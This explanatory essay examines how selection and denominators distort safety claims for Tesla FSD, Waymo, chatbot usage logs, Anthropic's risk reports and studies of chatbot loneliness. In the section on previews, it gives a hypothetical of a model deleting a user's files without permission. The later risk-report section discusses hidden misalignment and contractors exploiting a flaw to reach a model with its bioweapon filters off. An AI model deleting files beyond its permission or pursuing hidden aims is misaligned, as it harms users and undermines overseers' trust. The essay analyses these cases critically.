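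Separating the road types deals with most of the problem that Goodall found. Highways made up 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles. At the manual collision rate for each road type, FSD would have had about 750 collisions, but it had 382. The ratio of observed to expected collisions is therefore 0.51, compared with 0.39 before adjusting for road type. Road type explains a fairly small part of FSD's advantage, whereas it may have explained most of Autopilot's.

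But every type of road has easy and hard miles. Tesla says that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving, and that these could influence when drivers choose to engage FSD. It describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates. (Elsewhere in the same document it calls FSD "demonstrably safer than manual driving".)

Suppose FSD makes no difference to safety, and that a mile in rain, glare or heavy traffic is six times as risky as an easy mile. If drivers do 25% of their manual miles in such conditions but only 5% of their FSD miles, the ratio is:

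(0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6) / (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 6) = 1.25 / 2.25 = 0.56

This is almost exactly the ratio on highways. The ratio of 0.31 on arterial roads would require a more extreme difference, and an E-value can measure how extreme.

Tesla's own figures show that risk varies widely within a type of road. People driving Teslas manually had 0.12 major collisions per million miles on European highways and 0.21 on North American highways. The ratio is 0.55, the same as FSD's ratio on North American highways. Something about European highways or the people on them nearly halves the collision rate without FSD, and sorting miles by road type doesn't remove this difference.

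Tesla's list of uncontrolled factors also leaves out the driver. Comparing each person's driving with FSD on and off would control for age, temperament and home town, though not for when they choose to switch it on. Tesla doesn't report such a comparison. Its study of lane changes comes closest, because it covers only cars with the latest hardware whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes and manual driving had 528 in 106 million, so FSD's rate was about a hundredth of the manual rate. But owners who enabled FSD and rarely used it would still contribute mostly manual lane changes. Better driving alone also probably doesn't explain so large a difference, since emergency braking was only about five or six times less frequent in FSD's lane changes. People may be making the awkward or hurried lane changes themselves.

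Tesla's test drivers in Europe drove about a million miles with FSD without a collision that Tesla attributes to it. Ordinary European Tesla drivers would be expected to have only about one collision, major or minor, over that distance. Tesla's trained operators also drove nearly two million miles manually, to collect training data, without a collision. The clean record with FSD may therefore be due more to the drivers than to FSD.

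The improvement between 2024 and 2025 is harder to attribute to selection. On urban collectors, FSD's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.50 while its mileage there grew more than fivefold. If its advantage came only from drivers saving it for easy miles, then using it on so many more miles should have reduced the advantage. Tesla released a major new version of the software at the end of 2024, and better software is the most natural explanation. New users also joined, though, and the submission doesn't describe them. The 2024 figures are less flattering to what Tesla was selling at the time, since FSD then had little or no measured advantage on town and residential streets. (The residential figure comes from only 14 collisions.)

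### Seven times fewer collisions

Tesla claims more in its advertising than in its submission. In November 2025 it announced seven times fewer major collisions with FSD than an estimated average for all US vehicles. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that the average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks safety features that new cars have. He points out that Tesla's own figures show a much smaller benefit from turning FSD on. Cars using it went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, which is 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million but 1.8 times the 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

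The ratios in the table already use manually driven Teslas, so that objection doesn't affect them, but Koopman's points about owners and easy miles do. People who pay for FSD may be older, or live in richer places with better roads. They may also use it where driving is simple, and it reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too.

One of Koopman's comparisons gives a rough idea of how much the owners might matter. Teslas from before 2014, which had neither FSD nor active safety features, went 776,000 miles between major collisions off the highway, about 50% farther than the US average of 505,000. Koopman suggests that Tesla's drivers may be better, that they may drive in safer places, or that Tesla may miss some crashes. The two figures also count different crashes, because the US average includes those in which a vehicle was towed but no airbag went off.

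Selection could also make FSD look less safe than it is. Koopman cites anecdotes of drunk people using it to get home. If they would have driven anyway, they brought extra risk to FSD's record. If they drove only because they had FSD, the effect is moral hazard, not selection.

Koopman also criticises how Tesla assigns crashes. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD in a dangerous situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. If 100 of the 12,668 manual collisions in the 2025 data were counted against FSD instead, FSD's count would rise by 26% and the manual count would fall by less than 1%. Some of the worst crashes may be missing from the data because they destroy the equipment that reports them.

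Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might find FSD more dangerous than manual driving, "Or not." That seems right for the advertised claim. The objection about old cars doesn't apply to the European figures, and the one about roads applies only in part. These figures make a real benefit more plausible, but we can't determine its size from them.

In June 2026, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made several of the same criticisms in a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. They accused Tesla of comparing its airbag crashes with federal figures for towed vehicles when it could have used a federal category for airbag crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The senators asked whether the regulator had ever checked Tesla's claims. They urged it to make companies disclose their mileage (which the required crash reports leave out),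 road type and operating conditions. With those data, anyone could repeat Goodall's road adjustment. The senators did not ask for information about drivers, so the age correction would still rely on surveys.

Tesla had already defended its method in the notes to its public safety report, arguing that the federal data on towed vehicles are the closest match to its own definition of a major collision. It concedes that differences in reporting could push the US average up or down. It says that the comparison with manually driven Teslas is the most direct and that FSD's benefit there is "clear and undeniable". That comparison avoids most of the mismatch with federal data, but it is the one in which drivers choose when to use the system.

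### When Tesla admitted good drivers first

In 2021, Tesla let owners apply for an early version of FSD that could drive on city streets, and it admitted those with the highest Safety Scores first. Tesla calculates this score, which goes up to 100, from habits such as hard braking and following too closely. The policy was a reasonable precaution with unfinished software, but it meant that the first users were people who already drove carefully, or who did so while Tesla was scoring them.

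Suppose the drivers admitted first would have 0.6 crashes per million miles without the system, everyone else would have 1.0, and the system has no effect. At first, users crash 40% less often than other owners. Tesla then opens the system to everyone, and the newcomers soon account for half of the miles driven with it. The crash rate among users rises to 0.8, so the software appears to have got worse. If the software had instead improved enough to prevent a quarter of crashes, the rate would have stayed at 0.6 and the improvement would not have shown up in the data.

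Comparing the admitted drivers with their own past could make the system look worse than it is. Some of them got high scores because they had a lucky few weeks or drove with unusual care to qualify. Their driving would have returned to normal afterwards with or without FSD, another example of regression to the mean. A fairer method would adjust for risk by comparing users and non-users who had the same score over a long period before either could use the system.

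Tesla had dropped the score requirement well before the 2025 data, so the requirement can't explain the ratios in the table, but owners still choose whether to pay for FSD.

### Waymo's cars and the drivers they are compared with

Careful owners can't explain Waymo's crash record, but the company's choice of cities and streets can affect it, as can riders' choices of where and when to travel within them. To allow for this, Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Analysts use the same kind of observed-to-expected ratio for hospitals, but adjust for differences in patients rather than streets.

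In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) build such benchmarks. They all work for Waymo but use public data. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage for 2023 from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas, keep only passenger vehicles in traffic, and calculate separate crash rates for freeways and surface streets in each area.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If human drivers cover 100 million miles and have 100 collisions, each between two cars, there is one crash per million miles but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the comparable human rate is two crashed vehicles per million miles. Using one crash per million miles instead would make robotaxis look twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

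Automated cars should be compared with human drivers in the same place, because crash rates vary widely between cities. On freeways, human drivers had 2.4 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. An automated fleet with the same crash rate as Phoenix's drivers would look 71% safer than human drivers if it were compared with Atlanta's.

The risk also varies within a city. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. Robotaxi riders mostly want to go downtown, so 70% of the robotaxis' miles are there. Human drivers with that mix of miles would average 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A robotaxi fleet with 3 crashes per million miles therefore has a slightly higher crash rate than the city's human drivers, but a rate 38% lower than human drivers would have on the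 same mix of miles. Waymo's more recent benchmarks make a similar adjustment, and Waymo (2025) publishes its mileage by location, its crashes and its benchmark files, so outsiders can check the calculation.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off than its benchmark predicts, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. These percentages imply about 78 airbag crashes instead of the predicted 435, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) also reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury.

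An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found a smaller but still large difference over about 50 million of Waymo's miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo may do less well in dense traffic, or its riders may take it to busier parts of San Francisco than human drivers go to on average.

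Koopman's complaint about old cars could also apply to Waymo, whose human benchmark includes cars of every age. Insurance data suggest that the age of the cars makes little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models. The study matched human drivers by where they lived rather than where they drove, so it controls for location less closely than Waymo's own benchmarks do.

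Many crashes of human-driven cars are never reported to the police, while Waymo has to report even its minor crashes. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human rates to allow for the missing crashes. The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this would multiply the human rate by 1 / 0.68 = 1.47. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. If a correction of that size were entirely mistaken, the reduction would still be about 71%.

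The average driver may not be the right comparison either, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate by Goodall that sober, rested and attentive drivers crash at two-thirds of the overall rate. If the same proportion holds for airbag crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction would become 73% against such drivers. The right comparison depends on what riders would have done otherwise. A robotaxi that replaces a drunk person's drive home prevents more harm than one that replaces a taxi with a sober driver, but the benchmark is the same for both trips.

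Riders' choice of hour could also distort the comparison. Scanlon and colleagues list one earlier benchmark that adjusts for time of day, but the one used in Waymo's study of 56.7 million miles adjusts only for place. If people take Waymo mostly late at night, when human driving is probably more dangerous, the benchmark is too low and Waymo is safer than it appears. If they take it mostly at midday, the bias goes the other way. But to account for the whole 82%, the trips would have to be more than five times safer than the human driving in the benchmark, a larger gap than that between Phoenix's freeways and Atlanta's. Riders' choices seem unlikely to make that much difference after matching on place.

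Quartz (2026) reports a different criticism, that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. This doesn't bias a comparison with people driving in the same areas, but the result may not apply to snowy rural roads. Moving onto freeways could bias the comparison, because Waymo's benchmark is human driving on surface streets, where the national death rate per mile is 2.7 times that on freeways. If an analyst used that benchmark for a growing number of freeway miles, Waymo's record would seem to improve for the same reason that Autopilot's once looked so good.

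## Usage logs published by AI companies

A chatbot company's logs contain only what people typed and what the model replied, so if someone writes about suicide and then closes the window, the company doesn't learn what happened next. Companies can still count the conversations that look worrying, and some now publish those counts.

### From conversations to percentages

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so a company defines what it is looking for and runs a classifier, often another language model, over the conversations or a sample of them. It then divides the number of flags by the number of users or messages. The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

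| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society converts the first two user figures to 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several of these signs.

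The figures depend on the choice of denominator. In the user column, someone who writes one alarming message counts as much as someone who writes a hundred. The message column also depends on how much everyone else writes. If all the other users sent twice as many messages, the share of messages showing signs of psychosis would fall by nearly half, even though the same people would be just as ill. The definitions also differ in the suicide row, where the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts and the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

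When events are this rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are in crisis in a given week, and the classifier catches 800 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, which adds 999 people. The company would report 0.18%, though more than half of the people flagged would not be in crisis. Halving the false alarms would lower the figure to 0.13% with no change in anyone's health. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases, and warns that its future figures may not be comparable with these.

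Counts of blocked requests have the same weakness. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, in order to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A chart of blocked requests would show a steep fall that month even if people had asked the same questions as before.

OpenAI also estimates that a model update reduced unsatisfactory responses in these sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. This estimate depends less on who the users are, because it concerns how the model responds once a difficult conversation has begun, though it would also improve if the conversations were easier. Separately, clinicians compared responses in conversations chosen to be challenging and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed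 with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Outsiders can rarely check the usage data that AI companies publish. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of Claude usage. The groups worked with aggregate data, which can show patterns of use but doesn't let researchers reread a flagged conversation and judge whether the flag was correct.

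### Are 1.2 million people a week more than expected?

OpenAI gives no population rate to compare with its own, and a suitable one is hard to find. Health surveys often ask about suicidal thoughts over the past year, whereas OpenAI's figure covers a week. If 1% of adults plan or intend suicide at some point in a year, and each episode lasts four weeks, about 0.08% of adults are in one during any given week, and OpenAI's 0.15% looks like about twice the expected rate. If each episode lasts sixteen weeks, the weekly figure is about 0.31%, and 0.15% looks like about half the expected rate.

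Even with the right weekly rate, the comparison would be between people in crisis and people whose messages to ChatGPT were flagged by a classifier. The 0.15% excludes suicidal users who only ask ChatGPT about other things, and it includes people flagged by mistake.

One week's figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly figure is still 0.15%, and a small group is in lasting trouble. If they are different people each week and the user base stays the same, the yearly figure is 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%, and about one user in thirteen has a brief crisis during the year.

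A weekly count also gives extra weight to frequent users. If 1 million people use a chatbot every week and 4 million use it one week in four, about 1 million from each group are active in any given week. The frequent users are a fifth of all users but half of those the company counts that week. If people in distress use the chatbot more often, they will be over-represented for this reason alone.

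Users also differ from the public in their work. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that people in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of the Claude users in its survey, compared with 4% of American workers. They accounted for a similar share of Claude usage. If well-paid jobs like these protect people from some kinds of distress, Claude's users should look healthier than the public even if Claude does nothing for them.

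The dates sampled also affect the results. The share of Claude conversations that were personal rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked for more emotional support and medical advice. Tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the American filing deadline as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier editions each used a single week of data, so differences between two of them may partly reflect which weeks were sampled.

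Even if researchers solved all these problems, they would learn only whether ChatGPT's users are more distressed than other people, not whether ChatGPT caused their distress.

### When new users bring the rate down

A company can avoid the comparison with outsiders by tracking its own rate over time, but the people in that rate change. Consider a chatbot with two groups of users, whose risks are the same in both years:

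| Group | Users in year 1 | Users in year 2 | Harms per 10,000 users in each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk | 2 million | 3 million | 50 |
| Lower-risk | 8 million | 27 million | 5 |

Year 1: 10,000 + 4,000 = 14,000 harms among 10 million users, or 14 per 10,000

Year 2: 15,000 + 13,500 = 28,500 harms among 30 million users, or 9.5 per 10,000

The overall rate has fallen by 32%, although neither group is any safer and the number of harms has doubled. The rate could have fallen even if the company had made the chatbot worse. If each group's rate had risen by a fifth in year 2, the overall rate would have been 11.4, still lower than in year 1. Conversely, a company's overall rate can rise if it improves its chatbot while attracting a larger share of vulnerable users.

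An AI product's user base can change within months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays and says that sign-ups around February brought in more casual users. If coursework had shrunk and everything else had stayed the same, the personal share would have risen to 35 / 81 × 88 = 38%, which leaves 4 of the 7 points for other causes. These may include the new users and programmers moving their coding out of the chat product, which raises the personal share of the remaining conversations.

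The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Questions about sports scores would lower a harm rate, but newcomers looking for emotional support could raise it.

### Practice or departure

The finding that long-standing Claude users succeed about 5 percentage points more often than newer ones could arise even if nobody ever got better at using Claude. Imagine that half of all newcomers have skills that suit it and succeed in 60% of their conversations, while the other half succeed in 40%. Newcomers as a whole then succeed 50% of the time. Six months later, 60% of the first half are still using Claude but only 20% of the second half are. Three quarters of the remaining users are now from the more successful half, and their average is:

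0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

This reproduces Anthropic's gap. It requires the less successful people to leave twice as often as the others (80% versus 40%), which seems possible for a product that people can stop opening. They don't have to leave entirely, because Anthropic's analysis counts conversations, so disappointed people who use Claude less often have less weight in the average.

After Anthropic adjusted for the type of task, long-standing users still succeeded more often, though by a smaller margin. This suggests that easier work doesn't fully explain their success, but they may have written better prompts from their first day. The adjustment may also remove some of the effect of learning, since finding out which tasks Claude does well is part of getting better at using it. Claude itself judged whether the conversations succeeded, and the more collaborative way that experienced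 users work could have influenced its judgement.

The Decoder reported the result as showing that using AI well is a skill that improves with practice. Anthropic more cautiously notes that early adopters may also have had more technical backgrounds. Practice and users leaving probably both contribute to the result, but we can't tell from these data how much each does.

The company could test whether departures alone explain the gap by checking how its long-standing users did in their first month. In the example above, they were already succeeding 55% of the time. If real long-standing users started at 50% and rose to 55%, departures alone couldn't explain the gap, though improvements to Claude might. The June edition doesn't settle the question, and its survey analysis left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied, who probably include many disappointed users.

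### One model offered to different people

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want to use Mythos for work in those fields must apply through a verification programme.

A difference between Fable's and Mythos's incident rates could come from the safeguards or from the users. Suppose 1 in 10,000 Fable users attempts serious misuse and the safeguards stop 95% of them. That leaves 5 successful misusers per million users. Mythos has no safeguards in this example, but vetting has reduced the share of misusers to 1 in 200,000, which is also 5 per million. If someone concluded from the equal rates that the safeguards were useless and removed them from Fable, its rate would rise to 100 per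 million.

Counts of suspicious requests would be even harder to compare. Security researchers ask for help with attacks as part of their job, so Mythos could have many more flagged requests than Fable but fewer criminal users. Randomly assigning each verified organisation to one version or the other would isolate the effect of the safeguards, at least for those organisations.

Analysts may also disagree about which model an incident belongs to. TechSpot reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that triggered its safeguards went silently to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus then gave a harmful answer, one analyst might count it against Fable, because the person was using Fable, and another might count it against Opus.

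Mythos started in April 2026 as a preview for selected partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. A preview can reveal faults that don't depend on the user's intentions. If a model deletes an expert's files without permission, it will probably do the same to a beginner, who may be slower to notice. But a preview without any misuse is weak evidence about misuse after a general release. If 1 in 10,000 members of the public would try to misuse a model, a preview for 5,000 people chosen by lottery would have a 61% chance of including none of them. That chance is presumably higher for invited professionals. A general release to 10 million people would include about 1,000 people who would try to misuse the model.

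The users may also include people who were not invited. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could reach included Mythos Preview.

### Eleven months without a filter

Companies have begun to cite deployment records in formal arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) left out most of the evidence gathered after Claude Opus 4's release so that its analysis could carry over to later models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) listed usage patterns and experience with earlier models among its evidence about Mythos Preview.

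Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a gap in the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed there, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming (exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers), and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded from this review that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

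If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The better value for n here is the 50,000 contractors rather than the 133 million exchanges, because the average contractor produced 2,660 exchanges, which are not independent tests of whether contractors have bad intentions. This gives a limit of about 1 in 17,000, rather than 1 in 44 million. At that rate, as many as 6,000 people could be attempting misuse in a product with 100 million users. If Sonnet 5 detected only half of the real cases, the limit would double.

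The search was also weakest among the red-teaming transcripts, where a misuser could most easily have hidden because asking for dangerous information is part of the job. Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been genuine attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

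Selection also limits the argument. The contractors had signed up for paid work, and people who wanted help with a weapon had no special reason to join them unless word got out that the filters were off. Such people would have a reason to use a public model known to have no filters. The record therefore reasonably supports Anthropic's conclusion about those eleven months, but it gives very little support to the idea that the public could safely use a model without filters.

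The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, so the absence of reports from those platforms was not evidence of safety. Anthropic had published a risk rating of "very low" in February 2026 without considering the platforms, and has since changed its assessment for that month to "low". The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

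Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic argues that its current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that their developers haven't noticed. One of its four supporting arguments is its experience with earlier models, but people gave those models different work. Anthropic notes in the June Economic Index that most Claude use a year earlier was conversation, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. The median chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Someone who replies 13 times has more chances to notice odd behaviour, and less reason to worry about what Claude does between replies. Experience with older models in chats is therefore not equivalent to experience with newer models doing unsupervised tasks,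 even if the number of sessions is the same.

The *Risk Report* lists a related limitation: a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Its other arguments rely on how Anthropic trained the models and on direct tests of their behaviour. Both kinds of evidence matter more for tasks that nobody trusted the earlier models to do.

### Misuse that moves elsewhere

A provider's record can also improve because people who cause harm have moved to another provider. In a threat intelligence report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Such a report can show how criminals use Claude, but it can't be used to count those who have switched to another company's model.

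Suppose 200 criminals use one company's chatbot. The company improves its safeguards, and 150 of the criminals move to an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The company's count of misusers falls by 75%, but the total number of misusers stays at 200. If the open model refuses fewer requests, the harm may increase. If some of the 150 gave up instead, the safeguards would have prevented harm, but the company's count would still fall by the same 75%.

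In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency linked the rise largely to widely available attack software, combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, no AI company has a log of what they did. When they buy access through a reseller, the provider may see only the reseller's account, so one banned account could represent one criminal or several hundred.

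The agency's account fits the idea that attackers are avoiding well-guarded systems, but it doesn't show where the attackers came from. Low prices may have attracted people who had never used AI for attacks. The agency also says these attacks are easy to detect, which may explain part of the rise it sees. To show that attackers moved between providers, researchers would need to find misuse falling at one company as it rose elsewhere, and link the two through the attackers' identities or methods. Victims' reports can help researchers estimate the total number of attacks, because victims can report an attack whichever model the attacker used.

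## Surveys and follow-up studies of people who use AI by choice

Surveys can ask users how they are doing after a conversation ends, when logs no longer record anything. In November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link.

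Those other circumstances could plausibly include household money, safety at home and the relationship with a caregiver. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that these three had the strongest links with how respondents rated their lives. Young people who were well off on all three rated their lives 3.4 points higher, on a 10-point scale, than those badly off on all three.

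Suppose a quarter of young people have an unhappy home. Of these, 60% use an AI companion and 50% are lonely. Among everyone else, 24% use one and 20% are lonely. AI has no effect, so within each group users and non-users are equally lonely. Out of 1,000 young people there are then:

Users: 150 from unhappy homes and 180 others, of whom 75 + 36 = 111 are lonely, or 34%

Non-users: 100 from unhappy homes and 570 others, of whom 50 + 114 = 164 are lonely, or 24%

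A single survey would find a gap of about ten points whichever explanation was true. Other kinds of data could separate them:

| Explanation | Future users, before they start | Users, after a lottery takes AI away | Gap among people with similar homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes people lonelier | No lonelier than others | Become less lonely | Remains |
| Lonely people seek out AI | Already lonelier | No change | Remains |
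| Unhappy homes lead to both | Already lonelier | No change | Disappears |

More than one explanation can be true, since lonely people might turn to AI and then become lonelier. Gallup also used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries. This makes the one-third figure less reliable as an estimate for all young people, but even a perfect random sample would not have made the three explanations easier to tell apart.

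### Which came first

Researchers can find out who was lonely before they used chatbots by surveying the same people repeatedly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) repeatedly surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. At any given time, 26% to 30% of them were using chatbots socially, such as for conversation or advice on life decisions.

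In Folk and Dunn's surveys, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later. Those whose chatbot use had increased then tended to report more isolation in the next survey. This second result came from a single question about isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. So the evidence that lonely people seek out AI is stronger than the evidence that AI makes them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution, but The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) covered it under a headline with the claim that a chatbot "will just make you lonelier".

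The advantage of following the same person is easiest to see in an equation. For each survey, write:

Loneliness = a + b × chatbot use + u

Here a is whatever stays the same about the person, such as shyness, b is the effect of the chatbot, and u is everything else that varies over time. Subtracting one survey from the next gives:

Change in loneliness = b × change in chatbot use + change in u

The equation no longer contains a, the term for a person's stable traits, so a lifelong tendency to be lonely can no longer be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. A bad month still can be, because it is part of u, the term for influences that change over time, and it can lead someone to use a chatbot.

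Even when surveys measure chatbot use before loneliness, a later rise in loneliness may still have another cause. Suppose someone's marriage is slowly failing, and their loneliness rises from 3 to 5 to 7 on a 10-point scale over three surveys. By the second survey, they have started talking to a chatbot in the evenings. Their loneliness then rises again after their chatbot use has increased, just as it would if the chatbot had done the damage.

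Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, but events such as a breakup or a move did not predict more chatbot use, according to Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. That counts against the simplest version of the explanation that a bad month leads people to use chatbots more, though a slow decline may not involve any event a survey would list. By contrast, HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that users of AI companions often said in interviews that they had turned to them during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Only 979 of Folk and Dunn's participants completed all four surveys, so the results also depend on who kept answering.

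### Minutes that nobody assigned

Even a randomised trial can include a comparison shaped by participants' own choices. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 981 people run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot type (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and task (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked). But participants decided how long to keep talking. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28.

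Participants who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and used it in more problematic ways. But they chose how long to talk, so the study's randomisation gives no reason to think that those who talked for 28 minutes a day were otherwise like those who talked for one. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which accounts for many of the initial differences but not for later changes, such as a participant's life getting worse from day ten. They describe heavy use as correlated with these outcomes in their abstract, but write in one of their headings that usage "impacts" loneliness.

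How long people chose to talk also affects the comparison between types of chatbot, even though the types were assigned at random. People assigned to text talked for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging one. Fang and colleagues held talking time constant and found slightly less loneliness with either voice than with text. But talking time is partly a result of the chatbot, so this adjustment can bias the comparison.

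Comparing text and voice chatbot users who talked for the same amount of time can mislead. Suppose the type of chatbot makes no difference to loneliness, and half the people assigned to each type have a bad month, which makes them lonelier and makes them talk for two minutes longer each day. Text users talk for 4 minutes a day in a good month and 6 in a bad one. Voice is more fun, so voice users talk for two minutes longer than that, or 6 minutes in a good month and 8 in a bad one. Among people who talked for 6 minutes, all the text users are having a bad month and all the voice users are having a good one, so voice seems to protect against loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to text with everyone assigned to voice, regardless of talking time, would avoid this mistake.

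The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

### Warmer, more flattering or more personal chatbots

In most newer trials, researchers still choose which chatbot people use, but not whether they use one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford altered an open model's internal activity to make it act warmer and more eager to form a relationship, or colder and more formal. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

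People assigned to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people assigned to the colder ones, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Their mood was better straight after talking, but this wore off over the month. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health at the end was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small effects. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

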